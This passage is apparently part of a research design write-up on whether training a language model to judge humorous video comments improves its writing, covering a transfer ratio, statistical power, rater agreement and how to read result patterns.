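The remainder is how much the video raises the comment's probability. *RankAlign*'s measure of consistency is similar to this test, but it compares a model's writing with the model's own verdicts, whereas this test uses human labels.

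Formatting differences can also inflate a classifier's score. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a classifier for New Yorker captions that scored 0.996, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, because of stray differences in formatting. Without them, the score fell to 0.730. If GOD-level comments enter the dataset with different punctuation or spacing from ordinary ones, a language model will detect the difference.

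Researchers should look at the change in this score and ignore its level, because probability is a weak guide to quality. Tutone and colleagues found that people rated more predictable stories slightly higher, but the strongest correlation had an absolute value of only 0.23. A model might start out preferring ordinary comments simply because they are predictable.

If the share doesn't change, the model's own comments are less likely to have improved, and a researcher with a small budget might reasonably stop there. If it rises, the expensive test is still necessary, because a good comment can become more probable than an ordinary one and still be too improbable for the model to write.

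### The transfer ratio

Suppose readers do prefer the judging-only model's comments slightly. To tell whether that's a lot, it helps to know how much the same videos could have improved the writing through direct training. The transfer ratio is

(judging-only arm's gain in writing) ÷ (writing-only arm's gain in writing)

where the gain is an arm's win rate against the untrained model minus 50%. A ratio of 1 would mean that judging exercises improve writing as much as writing exercises do. Zero would mean no transfer, and a negative ratio would mean harm.

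Suppose the judging-only model wins 51% of its comparisons with the untrained model, and the writing-only model wins 62%. The gains over 50% are 1 point and 12 points, so the ratio is 1/12. Training on judging would therefore give about 8% of the benefit of training on writing exercises.

The ratio's precision depends on how precisely the two gains are measured. If each win rate came from 780 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio would run from about −21% to 38%. Narrowing it to ±10 percentage points would take about 6,700 comparisons per arm. If the writing arm doesn't clearly beat the untrained model, the denominator is close to zero and researchers shouldn't report a ratio.

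### How many comparisons it takes

The usual standard is 80% power, which means that a real effect of a given size would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five. These are approximate numbers for a two-sided test at the 5% level:

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 62% | 134 |

An experiment large enough to show that writing exercises work could easily be far too small to detect a slight benefit from judging exercises.

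Votes on the same pair of comments are not independent, because people who read the same two comments tend to agree. If ten people vote on each of 78 pairs, and votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the 780 votes give only about as much information as 280 independent ones. Collecting one vote on each of 780 different videos is much better, and GODBench has enough test videos for all six comparisons between the arms.

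Differences in taste also push results towards 50%. Suppose the trained model's comment is better in 60% of pairs, but each rater recognises the better comment only 70% of the time. The trained model would then win 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of votes. Detecting a 54% win rate takes about 1,220 comparisons, compared with 195 for a 60% win rate.

The rating workload is still manageable. Six comparisons with 780 votes each come to 4,680 votes. If a rater needs 75 seconds per vote, including the time to watch a video of average length, that is about 100 hours of work, or 200 with the best-of-eight round.

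The most likely mistake in this experiment is to run a small version, find no significant gain, and conclude that judging doesn't improve writing. With 100 comparisons and a true win rate of 55%, the result would be significant only about 15% of the time. If the trained model won 52 of the 100, the confidence interval would run from 42% to 62%. That range includes both substantial harm and a gain nearly as large as the one the writing exercises produced in the invented example.

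Showing that an effect is absent, or at least small, requires a different test. Researchers would decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, say any win rate between 45% and 55%, and then check whether the results rule out rates outside that range. If the true rate is exactly 50%, about 860 comparisons would give them an 80% chance of ruling those rates out. *HumorRank* found no significant difference between human and machine raters on 90 pairs, but that alone does not show that the difference is absent or small.

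### Reading the results

Researchers should also record the length of each arm's comments, because raters may prefer or dislike short ones. Repeating the analysis on pairs of similar length would show how much of a win or loss comes from length alone. In the table, "better" and "worse" refer to blind votes by people, and "no change" means an interval narrow enough to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

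| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Judging-only single drafts are better than both the untrained and the shuffled arm's | Judging gains reach writing, and the transfer ratio shows how far |
| Judging-only and shuffled drafts are better by the same amount | The videos or the extra training helped, and better judgment didn't |
| Judging scores rise, single drafts show no change, and the writing arm is better | There is a gap between judging and writing |
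| Single drafts show no change, but the trained judge picks better comments from eight | The training produced a useful selector and left the writer as it was |
| Good comments become more probable, but single drafts show no change | The model ranks comments better while writing, but good ones are still too improbable to appear |
| Only the reinforcement learning arm is better, and a layout-only copy isn't | Learning to reach the right verdict by reasoning helps writing where supervised judging exercises don't |
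| Mixed arm is better than a run on its writing half alone | Judging exercises add something for a developer who already has writing data |
| Judging-only and shuffled drafts are both worse | The answer format or the training itself harmed writing |
| Judging-only drafts are worse, but shuffled drafts aren't | The model learned something harmful from the likes, such as a taste for a stock format |
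| Comments become much shorter, and the loss disappears among pairs of similar length | The training made the output terse without making the jokes worse |
| Single drafts show no change, but the eight drafts repeat one joke and selection adds little | The model has lost variety |
| A judge trained on likes reports a gain, but people see no change | The model and the judge share a bias |
| Writing arm is no better than the untrained model | The data or the raters can't show an improvement, so the other results are inconclusive |
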